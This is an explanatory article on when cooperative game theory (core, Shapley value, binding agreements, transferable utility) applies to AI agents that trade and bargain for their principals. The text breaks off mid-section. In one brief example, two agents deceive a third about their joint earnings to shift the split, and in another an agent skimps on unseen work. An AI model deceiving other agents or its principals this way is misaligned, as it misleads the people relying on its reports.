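# When does cooperative game theory apply to AI agents? Binding agreements and transferable utility

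## What is a cooperative game, and what does it take for granted?

Cooperative game theory is the branch of game theory that studies how participants will, or should, divide what they obtain by acting together. It starts from what each possible group of them could obtain. The field dates to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and economists and political scientists have since used it. Its results depend on assumptions that people often fail to meet, above all that agreements are binding and that members of a group can freely transfer gains to one another. AI agents may or may not meet these assumptions better than people do.

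An AI agent is a software system, now usually running on a large language model, that chooses and takes actions towards a goal. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Such agents now spend real money. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, describes consumers using Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots to shop for them, and a Mastercard demonstration in which a snack maker gives an agent 400 dollars to buy images, music and advertising space for a campaign. Agents also bargain with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents running on the company's model Claude listed goods, made offers and closed sales inside the company, without a human approving any deal. *Diagon* (2026) is a testbed for markets in which agents buy and sell coding, analysis and similar work for their principals. Engineers have written standards that let an agent reach a service,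 pay for it and prove its identity. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares these standards and finds none that settles who gets a resource when many agents want it. Cooperative game theory has answers to a closely related question, how to share what a group earns, for any players that satisfy its assumptions.

### Players, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each participant gets depends on the others' actions as well as their own. The participants, called players, may be people, firms, states or programs. A strategy is a complete plan that gives a move for every situation in which the player might have to act. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome. The outcome may be money, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* also lists winning and feeling guilt, since only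 the player's own evaluation counts.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) set out the Nash equilibrium, the idea now central to non-cooperative game theory, the other branch of the subject. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided players may choose among their strategies at random. He assumed that each player acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with anyone else.

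The Prisoners' Dilemma shows most clearly why that assumption matters. *Coalitions* (Humphreys, 2008) gives a version in which two suspects each choose whether to keep quiet or give evidence against the other. If both keep quiet, each gets 1/3. If both give evidence, each gets 0. If only one gives evidence, that one gets 2 and the other gets −1. Each suspect does better by giving evidence, whatever the other does: 2 instead of 1/3 if the other keeps quiet, and 0 instead of −1 if the other gives evidence. In the only Nash equilibrium, therefore, both give evidence and get 0, though each would have been better off if both had kept quiet.

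If the suspects can sign enforceable contracts that include payments, they can do even better than mutual silence. One gives evidence while the other keeps quiet, and together they get 2 − 1 = 1, against 2/3 if both stay silent. The one who testified then pays the other 1 + α, where α is an agreed number from 0 to 1. The silent suspect ends with α and the other with 1 − α. Who testifies now hardly matters, and the suspects are left with the problem of dividing 1 between them when each alone can be sure of only 0. Humphreys points out that a very large class of two-player games reduces in the same way to the problem of dividing a dollar.

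### From strategies to coalitions

Cooperative game theorists start by reducing a game to one number for each coalition. A coalition is any group of players that may act together, including a single player, and the grand coalition contains every player. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total that S can secure. The characteristic function lists the worth of every coalition, so a three-player game is reduced to seven numbers.

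*Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) presents the characteristic function as the last in a series of abstractions. A game tree records who moves when and what each player knows at the time. A table of strategies and payoffs leaves out the timing and information, and the characteristic function leaves out the strategies too. Theorists accept this loss of detail because small points of procedure, such as who makes the first offer, can greatly change the predictions of more detailed models, and because, as Humphreys notes, an analyst will rarely know how the bargaining actually runs.

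Equilibrium also sometimes fails to rule anything out. Humphreys describes a game in which three players each write down a way of dividing a dollar among them. If at least two write the same division, everyone receives their share under it; otherwise nobody gets anything. If all three write the same division, however lopsided, no player can change the result alone, because the other two entries still match. Every division is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is the outcome in which each player claims the whole dollar and nobody gets anything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern studied a similar game and saw no way to predict what the players would do without considering agreements they make outside the game.

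### Three agents with 90 to divide

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, produce reports for paying clients, and none has the skills to finish one alone. In dollars, say, their worths are:

- v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0
- v(AB) = 60, v(AC) = 48, v(BC) = 30
- v(ABC) = 90

The three earn more together than any pair does, so it makes sense for them all to cooperate. They still have to decide how to divide the 90.

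One answer is the core, the set of divisions that no coalition blocks. A coalition blocks a proposed division if it could leave and give every member more. When a coalition's worth is a single sum, it can do this exactly when that sum exceeds the total its members would get under the proposal, as Ray writes in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*. Francis Edgeworth described the idea in 1881, and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in the 1950s.

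If A gets 40, B gets 30 and C gets 20, then A and B together get 70, more than the 60 they could earn as a pair. A and C get 60 but could earn only 48 as a pair, B and C get 50 but could earn only 30, and nobody can earn anything alone. No coalition gains by leaving, so this division is in the core. If C instead insists on 35, only 55 is left for A and B, who could leave, earn 60 and split it so that both are better off.

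C can get at most 30 in the core, because A and B must keep at least 60 between them. By the same reasoning, B can get at most 42 and A at most 60. The divisions (18, 42, 30) and (60, 30, 0) are both in the core, so A might reasonably end up with anything from a fifth to two thirds of the money. The core excludes proposals that would drive someone out, and the agents have to bargain over those that remain.

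Some games have no core division. In a core division, each pair's joint share must be at least the pair's worth. Adding the three pairs' conditions counts every agent's share twice, so twice the total must be at least 60 + 48 + 30 = 138, and the total must be at least 69. If A, B and C together earned only 65, they would still earn more than any pair, but however they divided the 65, some pair could block the division. The dollar game has no core division either, although equilibrium reasoning allowed every outcome there. Any two players can take the whole dollar, so whatever the three agree on, two of them can do better by dropping the third.

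In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed paying each player according to what it adds to the group. The players join one at a time, in random order, and each gets credit for the increase in the group's worth when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, of which there are six for three players.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
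| A, C, B | 0 | 42 | 48 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 48 | 42 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 38 | 29 | 23 |

In the second row, for instance, A arrives and earns nothing, C's arrival raises the worth to 48, and B's raises it from 48 to 90. The averages come to (38, 29, 23). The general formula groups together the orders in which the same players arrive before player i. With n players in all and |S| of them in coalition S, the value is

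φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains i.

Shapley showed that this average is the only rule that meets four requirements. The shares must add up to the worth of the grand coalition. Players who contribute the same to every coalition must get the same share. A player who never contributes anything must get nothing. When two games are added together, each player's share must equal the sum of its shares in the separate games. Serrano grants that this last requirement is mostly a mathematical convenience, but H. Peyton Young later reached the same rule without it, by requiring instead that a player's share depend only on its own contributions. Serrano treats the value chiefly as a standard for what each player ought to get, whereas Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it an advance evaluation of a player's prospects.

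The division (38, 29, 23) lies in the core because of the particular numbers in this game, but the Shapley value can fall outside the core. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a market in which a left and a right glove together fetch a dollar and a single glove fetches nothing. If one player owns a left glove and two others own a right glove each, the Shapley value gives the left glove's owner about 67 cents and the other two about 17 cents each. The left owner and either right owner together receive less than the dollar they could make without the third player, so they would block this division. The only division in the core gives the left owner the whole dollar.

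### What the seven numbers leave out

Suppose A, B and C agree to split the 90 dollars as (40, 30, 20), and the client pays all of it into A's account. A now owes the others 50 dollars, but nothing in the characteristic function gives A a reason to pay. Nash explicitly assumes an enforcer, writing that in a cooperative game the players may form coalitions "which will be enforced by an umpire". Humphreys goes further and defines a coalition as a group whose agreement some outside party enforces. The core requires enforcement both of the agreement among all three and of any agreement between A and B to leave and split their 60 dollars, since a threat to leave is not very credible if the two who leave expect to cheat each other.

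Both solutions also treat the 90 as a sum that the agents can divide in any way. Serrano states the assumption behind this, which is that players can use something like money to transfer payoff to one another at a one-to-one rate. If a tenth of every transfer were lost to fees, B and C would receive only 45 of the 50 dollars A sent them, and the split (40, 30, 20) would be impossible. A bigger problem arises if part of the payment is something only A can use, such as access to a database, because then no single number describes what the three have to share. Nash thought the assumption "unnecessarily restrictive" and preferred to model any possible transfers as moves in the game.

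If A and B leave without C, their worth in the example stays at 60 whether C retires or offers the same client a lower price. Shapley defined a coalition's worth as what it can be sure of winning whatever the other players do, and conceded that such a number "is not always an adequate description of the game". It understates what the coalition can expect when outsiders could harm the coalition only by badly hurting themselves. Ray limits the characteristic function to situations in which coalitions have no external effects on one another.

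The agents must also agree on how much each group could earn. Much of classical game theory assumes complete information, which *Game Theory and Strategic Interaction*, an encyclopedia article, explains as all relevant information being common to the players. In practice, A and C may be the only ones who know what they could earn as a pair. If the true figure is 48 dollars but they persuade B that it is 54, the Shapley division of the same 90 dollars moves from (38, 29, 23) to (39, 27, 24). A and C each gain a dollar, and B loses two. *BazaarBench* (2026), which studies AI agents trading on consumer marketplaces, does not assume that agents are honest and checks their claims about an item against its recorded owner and condition.

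Finally, the game fixes the list of players, so nobody can join, leave or arrive twice. Yet players may care who is on the list. Without C, A and B would have 60 to divide, and the Shapley value would give them 30 each. With C, the total is half as large again, but the Shapley value gives B only 29, so B would slightly prefer that C had never appeared if the agents share by that rule. Shapley noticed a related possibility among his glove owners. When there is one right glove too many, competition drives the price of right gloves to zero. The owners of right gloves might then choose two of their number to withdraw, with or without compensation, so that left gloves are in surplus instead. Fewer pairs would be made, but the remaining owners of right gloves could charge more.

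## What makes an agreement binding, and what changes when it is?

An agreement is binding when no party can profit by breaking it, because something outside the original game would stop or punish the breach. In the three-agent example, the agreement is binding if a court will make A pay the 50 dollars it owes B and C. If A has only given its word, B and C have to consider whether paying is in A's interest.

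### How enforcement became the dividing line

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not divide games into cooperative and non-cooperative ones. Half of their book concerns coalitions, binding agreements and side payments, which are transfers that players make as part of an agreement (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). The book also analyses two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to agree on.

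Nash introduced the distinction in 1951, but his version combined communication with enforcement. His cooperative players could talk and make enforceable deals, while his non-cooperative players could do neither. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended his theory of bargaining to situations in which players can make threats. Threats raise the same problem as promises, since carrying one out often hurts the player who made it, and a player free to back down probably will.

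John Harsanyi used commitment alone to define cooperative games. In *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, Harsanyi (1966) classed a game as cooperative when the players' commitments are enforceable. At the 1994 seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, he described cooperative games as those in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, and so "fully commit themselves to specific strategies".

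The P2P Foundation's *Cooperative vs Non-Cooperative Games* explains that "cooperative" refers to the institutions around the players, not to their feelings about each other. Two firms that detest each other play a cooperative game if a court will enforce whatever they sign. Friends who have no way to enforce an agreement play a non-cooperative game, even if they end up helping each other. A background paper from the Nobel Prize (2018) describes cooperative theory as starting from the binding agreements open to the players, and non-cooperative theory as starting from their strategies.

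### One dilemma, with and without enforcement

The mathematician Albert Tucker invented the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950 for a talk to psychologists at Stanford. Using rounder numbers than the earlier version makes the game easier to work with. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without any agreement both players defect, for the same reason as before, and get 1 each.

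Suppose the players can talk first. Alger (1980), in *Equilibria Achieved with Communication*, modelled this by having each player send a message that names an action for every player. If all the messages match, the players have an agreement. Each then chooses an action, and anyone who breaks the agreement incurs a penalty. Alger proved that when the penalty is zero, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the game without messages. Talk might still help players choose among several equilibria, but the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one. If A believes B's promise to cooperate, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so B's promise gives A no reason to keep its own promise.

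Alger represented binding agreements by making the penalty for breaking them infinite. In this game any penalty above 1 is enough, because a player who breaks the agreement gains only 3 − 2 = 1. A player who refuses to sign can expect the other to defect, and then gets at most 1. Signing and cooperating is therefore an equilibrium, in which both players get 2.

Mutual defection is still possible when agreements are enforced. If A expects B not to sign, A's signature changes nothing, and both may as well defect. Alger's theorem for binding agreements allows any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others cannot stop it from getting, which here is 1. Mutual defection meets this condition and is ruled out only if the two players can change their strategies together. Gavan (2025), in *Negotiated Binding Agreements*, finds a similar problem in talks that run for many rounds and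 end when everyone confirms the same proposal. Players have no reason to propose or confirm a better deal if they expect the other side to refuse it.

### Four things that people call commitment

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party wants to keep as long as the others keep it. For example, drivers who agree to keep to the right have little need for police to enforce the agreement. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the only self-enforcing agreement is for both players to defect.

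A third party can also enforce an agreement, by punishing whoever breaks it or by carrying out the terms itself. Cooperative game theorists usually have this case in mind. The third party must be able to see what the others did and be willing to act on it.

In a unilateral commitment, a player restricts its own future actions without needing anyone's consent. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) gives the example of a general who burns the bridge behind his troops. Unilateral commitments and threats can both improve a player's bargaining position. Harsanyi derived from Nash's theory that a threat helps only if carrying it out would raise the opponent's costs of conflict by a larger proportion than the player's own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, unilateral commitment does not help. If A commits to cooperating, B defects and A gets 0. Committing to defect changes nothing, because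 A would have defected anyway.

The remaining possibility is a mutual conditional commitment, in which each player binds itself to cooperate if the other is bound in the same way. If both do this, each gets 2. But A's commitment then depends on B's, which depends on A's. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* defines conditional commitments, made before play, in a way that avoids this circularity. Programs that can read each other's code offer another way to avoid it. The problem is easier when A can watch B move first, because A can then bind itself to copy B's move. B gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it doesn't.

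Players who can bind themselves perfectly usually still need an enforceable agreement to reach an efficient outcome, unless their commitments can depend on each other. Bade and colleagues show this in a model where two players each choose from a continuous range, such as possible tax rates. Both players first rule out parts of their own range for good, at the same time, and then choose from what is left. In every equilibrium, at least one player ends up doing what is best for itself given the other's action. That player could move slightly in the direction the other prefers and lose almost nothing, and the other could make a small move that benefits the first player in return. Both would gain, so the outcome is inefficient except in rare coincidences. Letting the players commit gradually, over several rounds, makes no new outcomes possible.

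The proof covers two players with smooth payoffs and outcomes away from the ends of the range, so it does not apply directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A simpler argument gives the same answer there. Both players will cooperate only if both have ruled out defecting, and in that case either one would have done better by keeping the option to defect.

Restricting only one's own choices can still help both sides. Bade and colleagues describe two countries that compete for mobile capital and therefore set their taxes too low. If one commits to a higher rate, the other benefits from raising its rate too. Both end up better off than before, although another pair of rates would be even better for both.

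### Repeated play as a substitute for enforcement

Players who expect to meet again can punish each other. In his Nobel lecture, Aumann (2018) says the theory of repeated games explains trust, loyalty and revenge as self-interested behaviour.

Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, and it is low if the players are impatient or if the relationship may well end soon. Both players follow grim trigger, which means they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever.

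If both keep to the rule, each gets

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. For a player who does not discount future payoffs, this means that the chance of another round must always be at least 1/2. The threat is also credible, because defecting is the best reply when each player expects the other to defect forever. The strategies therefore remain an equilibrium from every later point in the game, which makes them a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

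The calculation also shows how large a promise a relationship can support. A player who defects gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round. Those losses are worth δ / (1 − δ) today, or 4 when δ is 0.8, so the relationship works like a deposit of 4 that the player forfeits by defecting. That is enough to deter defection in ordinary rounds, but not in an unexpected round with stakes ten times as high, where defecting gains 10.

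Even among patient players, repetition allows many equilibria, and the players still have to settle on one. Defecting in every round is an equilibrium whatever δ is. An arrangement in which B always cooperates and A defects every third round is also an equilibrium if both are patient enough. A then averages 7/3 and B averages 4/3, which B accepts because mutual defection would give it only 1. The folk theorem extends this to every division that gives each player more than the other could hold it down to. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, calls such results "irritating" because a theory that explains cooperation this way also predicts many other outcomes.

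Mistakes are another difficulty. Suppose that in each round there is a 10 per cent chance that both players wrongly believe somebody has defected. Under grim trigger this has the same effect on incentives as a shorter relationship, and the condition becomes 0.9δ ≥ 1/2, or δ of at least 5/9. That is only slightly more demanding, but cooperation now lasts ten rounds on average and then ends for good. A more forgiving rule would survive errors better but deter defection less.

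Repetition doesn't help strangers who meet only once, and it may not help players who know which round will be their last. In the last round, neither player has future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Players who can talk to each other may agree to drop the punishment. After a defection, grim trigger lowers each player's payoff by 1 in every round, so both would gain by agreeing to start afresh. If they expect to forgive each other, the threat no longer deters defection.

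### What a signature settles

Ray assumes that an agreement binds once the parties have signed it, whether courts, social pressure or repeated play enforces it. Before signing, a player may reject an offer, make another, or sign with a smaller group instead. Perfect enforcement therefore does not guarantee that the players will sign the best agreement available to them.

In one of Ray's examples, the outcome depends on whether the players can reopen a deal. In round numbers, player 1 can earn 100 with either player 2 or player 3, all three together can earn 120, and no other group earns anything. Whoever rejects an offer makes the next one, which pushes very patient players towards equal shares of 50 each in a pair or 40 each among three. If agreements are permanent, player 1 signs with just one partner to get the larger share, and the players never earn the extra 20 from working together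 as three.

If the signatories can renegotiate, a pair still forms first, but it later brings in the third player and the group earns the full 120. The partner that signed early is now willing to admit the newcomer because nobody can cut that partner's share without its consent. The newcomer gets less than the other two. Ray shows that renegotiation eventually leads to efficient outcomes like this one when no group's earnings depend on what outsiders do, although strategies that depend on past play can prevent this.

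Ray treats an agreement as binding if certain people can veto changes to it. A change needs the approval of everyone whose coalition membership would change, and of everyone whose share would change because the members are dividing their earnings differently. A player who loses money because outsiders have regrouped has no veto. A binding agreement in this sense doesn't have to be permanent, since the parties can cancel it whenever they all want to, but it still protects each of them from the others.

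Whether permanence or a veto is the better description depends on the case. Ray observes that a call to war is close to irreversible, at least for a while, and so is a decision to build a polluting factory if replacing it with a clean one later would be very expensive. If firms can add pollution controls to existing plants, they can revise the decision at moderate cost. A player might also declare that it will never join the others unless they offer it more than it earns alone, so the commitment itself specifies when the player may join.

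### Binding for some promises and not for others

A party that cares only about money keeps a promise if the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance of having to pay, exceeds the gain from breaking it. Below that point the penalty has no effect, and above it the promise is as good as certain. For a single promise, then, the difference between cooperative and non-cooperative games is not quite one of degree, even though real penalties are neither zero nor infinite.

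The claim is more convincing for a whole relationship, because the same penalty may be large enough to enforce some promises but not others. Suppose that cheating B and C would get A banned from a marketplace, costing it 30 dollars in lost business. A will then pay a debt of 20 dollars but not one of 50. The agents could solve this by having the client pay in two instalments of 45 dollars, so that A never owes more than 25 at a time. Agreements also differ in how long they bind, and Ray notes that those that bind for only one period call for a different theory from those that bind until the signatories release each other.

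Some actions are also much easier to enforce than others. A contract can specify a payment and a delivery date, but an outsider may be unable to tell how carefully B checked its part of a report. The P2P Foundation page strictly defines a game as cooperative only if binding agreements can cover everything the players affect and care about, and few real dealings meet that standard. Theorists can still use the cooperative model for the enforceable part, provided they work out how the players will behave in the rest. Ray does this by assuming binding agreements within each coalition and Nash equilibrium between coalitions.

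The worth of a coalition also depends on which promises its members can be held to. If B can skimp on its checking without anyone noticing, and the client would pay only 75 dollars for the poorer report, then A, B and C have 75 dollars to divide instead of 90.

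## When can a coalition's gains be treated as one sum to divide?

A, B and C divide dollars, but each cares about the utility the dollars bring. One number can fully describe a coalition's gains only if a member who gives up one unit of utility can always raise another member's utility by exactly one unit. Game theorists call this condition transferable utility, or TU.

The condition can be stated precisely using a graph with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The pairs of utilities that the two can reach together form a region, and its outer edge is the efficient frontier, where neither can gain unless the other loses. *Transferable utility and demand functions* (Chiappori and Gugl, 2020) defines utility as transferable if some way of measuring each player's utility makes the frontier a straight line with slope −1 at all prices and incomes. The two utilities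 then add up to the same total everywhere on the line, and that total is the coalition's worth. A rise in income may push the line outwards, but it must not bend or tilt it. With more than two players, the frontier is a flat surface on which the utilities have a constant sum.

### Why money is not enough

The rules determine whether players can pay one another, while transferable utility depends on the players' preferences. Kaneko and Wooders show in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games* that either can be present without the other. In one of their examples, three voters choose between x and y by majority. The first two value x at 10 and y at 0, and the third values x at 0 and y at 15. If the voters may pay each other, they can choose x and have the first two pay the third 5 each, which gives payoffs of (5, 5, 10). If the law forbids buying votes, the only possible payoffs are (10, 10,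 0) and (0, 0, 15), even though the voters' preferences haven't changed.

The opposite failure occurs when players can pay each other, but how much money they have changes how much they would pay for an outcome. Suppose A and B must share one of two offices. A would pay 30 dollars to have the first office instead of the second. B prefers the second, and would pay 20 dollars for it when poor and 40 when rich. If B is poor, both prefer the first office with A paying B 25 dollars to the second with no payment. If B is rich, both prefer the second office with B paying A 35 dollars to the first with no payment. A and B therefore cannot work out their joint gain first and divide it afterwards, because the better office depends on how they divide their money.

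Quasi-linear utility rules this out. A player has quasi-linear utility if its utility is

u(x) + t,

where x is everything about the outcome except money, and t is the money the player receives, or a negative number if it pays. The amount it would pay to have one x instead of another is then the same however much money it has. Kaneko and Wooders trace this to one condition on preferences: a player who is indifferent between two packages stays indifferent when the same sum of money comes with each. If B's 20 dollars never changed, A and B would always choose the first office and could then settle the payment separately. A coalition's worth is the largest total of u(x) that its members can reach.

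These numbers measure willingness to pay, so adding them does not mean comparing how happy people are. A dollar may still matter far more to a poor member than to a rich one. Kaneko and Wooders regard the condition as a reasonable approximation when the payments are small compared with the players' incomes.

### The exact conditions

Quasi-linear utility is enough for TU but stricter than necessary. It implies that people who become richer spend all the extra money on a single good and buy no more of anything else. Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?*, found the exact condition for people who trade goods that each of them consumes privately. Subject to some technical conditions, utility is transferable if and only if the most that person i can achieve by spending m dollars at prices p has the form

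α(p) m + βᵢ(p).

In what economists call the Gorman polar form, each person's utility rises linearly with spending, and at any given prices an extra dollar adds the same amount, α(p), for everyone. Only the starting level, βᵢ(p), may differ between people. Everyone therefore spends an extra dollar in the same way. If A would spend 40 cents of it on food, so would B, whichever of them is richer. Moving a dollar from A to B then leaves their combined purchases unchanged.

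Groups also share some goods, such as a family's home. Chiappori and Gugl extended the result to cover these. Let X stand for the shared goods and ρᵢ for what person i spends privately. Utility is transferable if and only if each person's best achievable utility has the form

α(X, p) ρᵢ + βᵢ(X, p),

with the same α for everyone. The value of a private dollar may now depend on the shared goods, as long as it does so equally for all members. Adding up the members' utilities gives α(X, p) times their total private spending, plus the sum of the β terms. How they divide the private spending makes no difference to this sum, so the members can agree on the best home before they discuss who gets the rest of the money.

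The requirement that α be the same for everyone is stricter than it looks. In one of Chiappori and Gugl's examples, two people have identical tastes, agree on the shared goods however they divide their money, and have a straight frontier. Each also values free time, and every hour of it costs them an hour's wage. If each spends half of their private budget on free time and one earns four times the other's wage, a dollar gives the lower-paid person twice as much utility. Counting that person's utility at half its value would restore the slope of −1, but only until one of the wages changed. Chiappori and Gugl conclude that the main drawback of assuming TU is how little it allows the members of a group to differ.

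### A test on Spanish households

Economists who study families often assume TU because it lets them treat a household as a single shopper. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2012), in *Is utility transferable?*, ran what they believed to be the first test of this assumption on real purchases. They used data on 1,585 Spanish households headed by married couples in which the husband worked full-time and the wife was outside the labour force. The data covered eight quarters of each household's spending on 15 kinds of goods, three of which, including energy for the home, they treated as shared.

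The test was whether generalised quasi-linear utility functions could explain a household's purchases in all eight quarters at the prices it faced. These functions are like u(x) + t, except that the value of a dollar may depend on the shared goods, in the same way for every member. They could explain the purchases of 49 per cent of the households, while plain quasi-linear utility could explain none.

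The 49 per cent pass rate is weaker support than it sounds. Cherchye and colleagues also simulated random purchases within each household's budget, and on average about 60 per cent of these passed the same test, slightly more than the real households. Random purchases almost never passed the test for plain quasi-linear utility, which makes the zero pass rate on that test more informative. Small errors in the recorded prices could still explain the failures in both tests. If these errors have a standard deviation of 1.1 per cent, the general form can no longer be rejected for any household, and at 1.6 per cent neither can the plain form.

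Failing the test doesn't rule out TU either. Cherchye and colleagues took generalised quasi-linear utility to be necessary for TU, but Chiappori and Gugl later showed that it is necessary only when there is a single private good. With several private goods, other utility functions also allow TU. The Spanish data are therefore compatible with TU holding in every household or failing in many.

### When the outcome is uncertain

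Suppose A and B have 100 dollars to divide. A's utility equals the money it gets, and B's equals the square root of the money it gets.

| B's money | A's utility | B's utility | B's utility squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 | 64 | 6 | 36 |
| 64 | 36 | 8 | 64 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The first 36 dollars A gives B raise B's utility by 6, while the last 36 raise it by only 2. The frontier is curved, so transferable utility appears to fail.

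If every outcome is certain, the curve is only an effect of the scale, because B's utility only ranks outcomes and squaring it doesn't change the ranking. On the squared scale, B's utility equals its money, so the two utilities always add up to 100 and TU holds.

Lotteries remove this freedom. A coin toss between 0 and 100 dollars gives B an expected utility of 5, the same as a certain 25 dollars. On the squared scale, the toss would have an expected utility of 50, which wrongly implies that B values it as much as a certain 50 dollars. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a utility scale which ranks lotteries correctly by their expected utility can be changed only by multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant, and neither change makes B's utility linear in money.

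With lotteries, then, quasi-linear preferences over riskless outcomes no longer guarantee TU. Kaneko and Wooders also require players to be risk-neutral, meaning they are indifferent between a coin toss for two sums of money and receiving the average for sure. They defend this assumption for players who face many similar deals, each small compared with their income, and who can borrow after a bad result and save after a good one. Looking only at the average is reasonable for such players, but usually not for a player who stakes most of its wealth on one deal.

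### When payments have a ceiling

Even risk-neutral players need enough money to make the payments. Suppose A and B both care only about money, a client pays 100 dollars into A's account, and A's principal allows it to pass on at most 30. The frontier runs with slope −1 from (100, 0) to (70, 30) and stops there, so A and B cannot split the money equally.

Suppose A can also help B by taking over some of B's work, which costs A 2 dollars for every dollar it saves B. The frontier then continues at this rate from (70, 30) to (0, 65), and the best equal outcome is about 43 each instead of 50. Stretching B's utility scale above 30 would straighten this frontier, but the kink moves with the ceiling, so a different ceiling would need a different scale. The stretched scale would also misrepresent how B feels about risk.

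In the three-agent example, the Shapley division (38, 29, 23) requires A to pass on 52 of the 90 dollars. With a ceiling of 40 dollars, A cannot pay this amount, but one cannot tell that from the seven worths. Kaneko and Wooders warn that the problem can become serious in large games, where a solution may require some players to pay more than they have. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2015), in the published version of *Is utility transferable?*, likewise have to assume that every household member holds some of the money-like good, which they admit is a strong assumption.

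### Replacing the number with a set

When TU fails, theorists describe each coalition S by the set V(S) of every list of utilities its members can reach together. They call the result a non-transferable utility (NTU) game. In the square-root example, V(AB) contains (64, 6), (36, 8) and anything worse for both, but not (50, 8). A TU game is the special case in which V(S) contains every list whose total is no more than v(S).

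The core carries over easily. A coalition S blocks a proposal if V(S) contains a list that gives every member more, and checking this doesn't require comparing different players' utilities. The Shapley value is harder to extend because it depends on how much each player adds to a coalition, which can't be found by subtracting one set from another.

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, solved the problem by temporarily pretending that the players can transfer utility. The method, known as the λ-transfer value, has four steps:

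1. Give each player a positive weight λ, which serves as an exchange rate for its utility.
2. For each coalition, find the largest weighted total of utilities in V(S), and treat it as the coalition's worth.
3. Work out the Shapley value of this TU game.
4. Divide each player's share by its weight. If the players can reach the resulting utilities without transferring any, the method has found a value of the original game. If they can't, try other weights.

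Suppose neither player in the square-root example can earn anything alone. If each has a weight of 1, the largest total of A's money plus the square root of B's is 100.25, and the Shapley value gives each half, or about 50. These weights fail because B would need about 2,500 dollars to have a utility of 50, and the players have only 100 dollars between them. If B's weight is 11.55 instead, the largest weighted total is 133.3, reached when A has 66.7 dollars and B has 33.3. Half of that total is 66.7 dollars for A and a utility of 66.7 / 11.55 = 5.77 for B, which takes 33.3 dollars. The two amounts add up to 100 dollars, so the players can reach this outcome.

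B therefore gets a third of the money, whereas each player gets half in the certain-outcome version, where TU held. B gets less because it dislikes risk. Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains, gives the same answer, and the two methods agree in every two-player game of this kind.

The weights determine both which total the group should maximise and what counts as an equal share of it. Shapley held that such utility comparisons emerge from bargaining, as people find out how badly each of them wants something. Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, compares the weights to market prices, which likewise have to be found by looking for values that satisfy all the conditions at once.

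Aumann also proved that the λ-transfer value is the only rule that meets a list of requirements drawn from Shapley's work on TU games and Nash's on bargaining. One requirement is that removing an option the players would not have chosen should not change the result. Aumann recalls a committee that had decided to invite one of three speakers and then learned that one of the other two could not have come. The other members, all eminent theorists, laughed when he suggested reopening the discussion, since the unavailable speaker was not the one they had chosen.

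Some games have several λ-transfer values, and a few have none. Aumann did not mind the multiple values, since different courts also reach different reasonable judgments in identical cases.

### The dispute over Roth's and Shafer's examples

Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, argued that the method can give results that rational players would never accept. In a version of Roth's example with round numbers, A and B get 50 each if they work together. If C works with either of them, C gets 80 and the partner gets 20. Nobody can earn anything alone or transfer anything to another player. All three together can only choose which pair will form, possibly by lottery.

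With equal weights, every pair is worth 100, and so are all three players together. This is the dollar game again, and the Shapley value is 33.3 each. The players can reach that outcome through a lottery in which A and B form the pair with probability 7/12 and each of the other pairs forms with probability 5/24, so the method accepts it. But A and B can get 50 each by working together, and C can offer neither of them more than 20. In the real dollar game, C could win A over by offering 60. Here C cannot transfer any of its 80, but the method calculates C's value as if it could.

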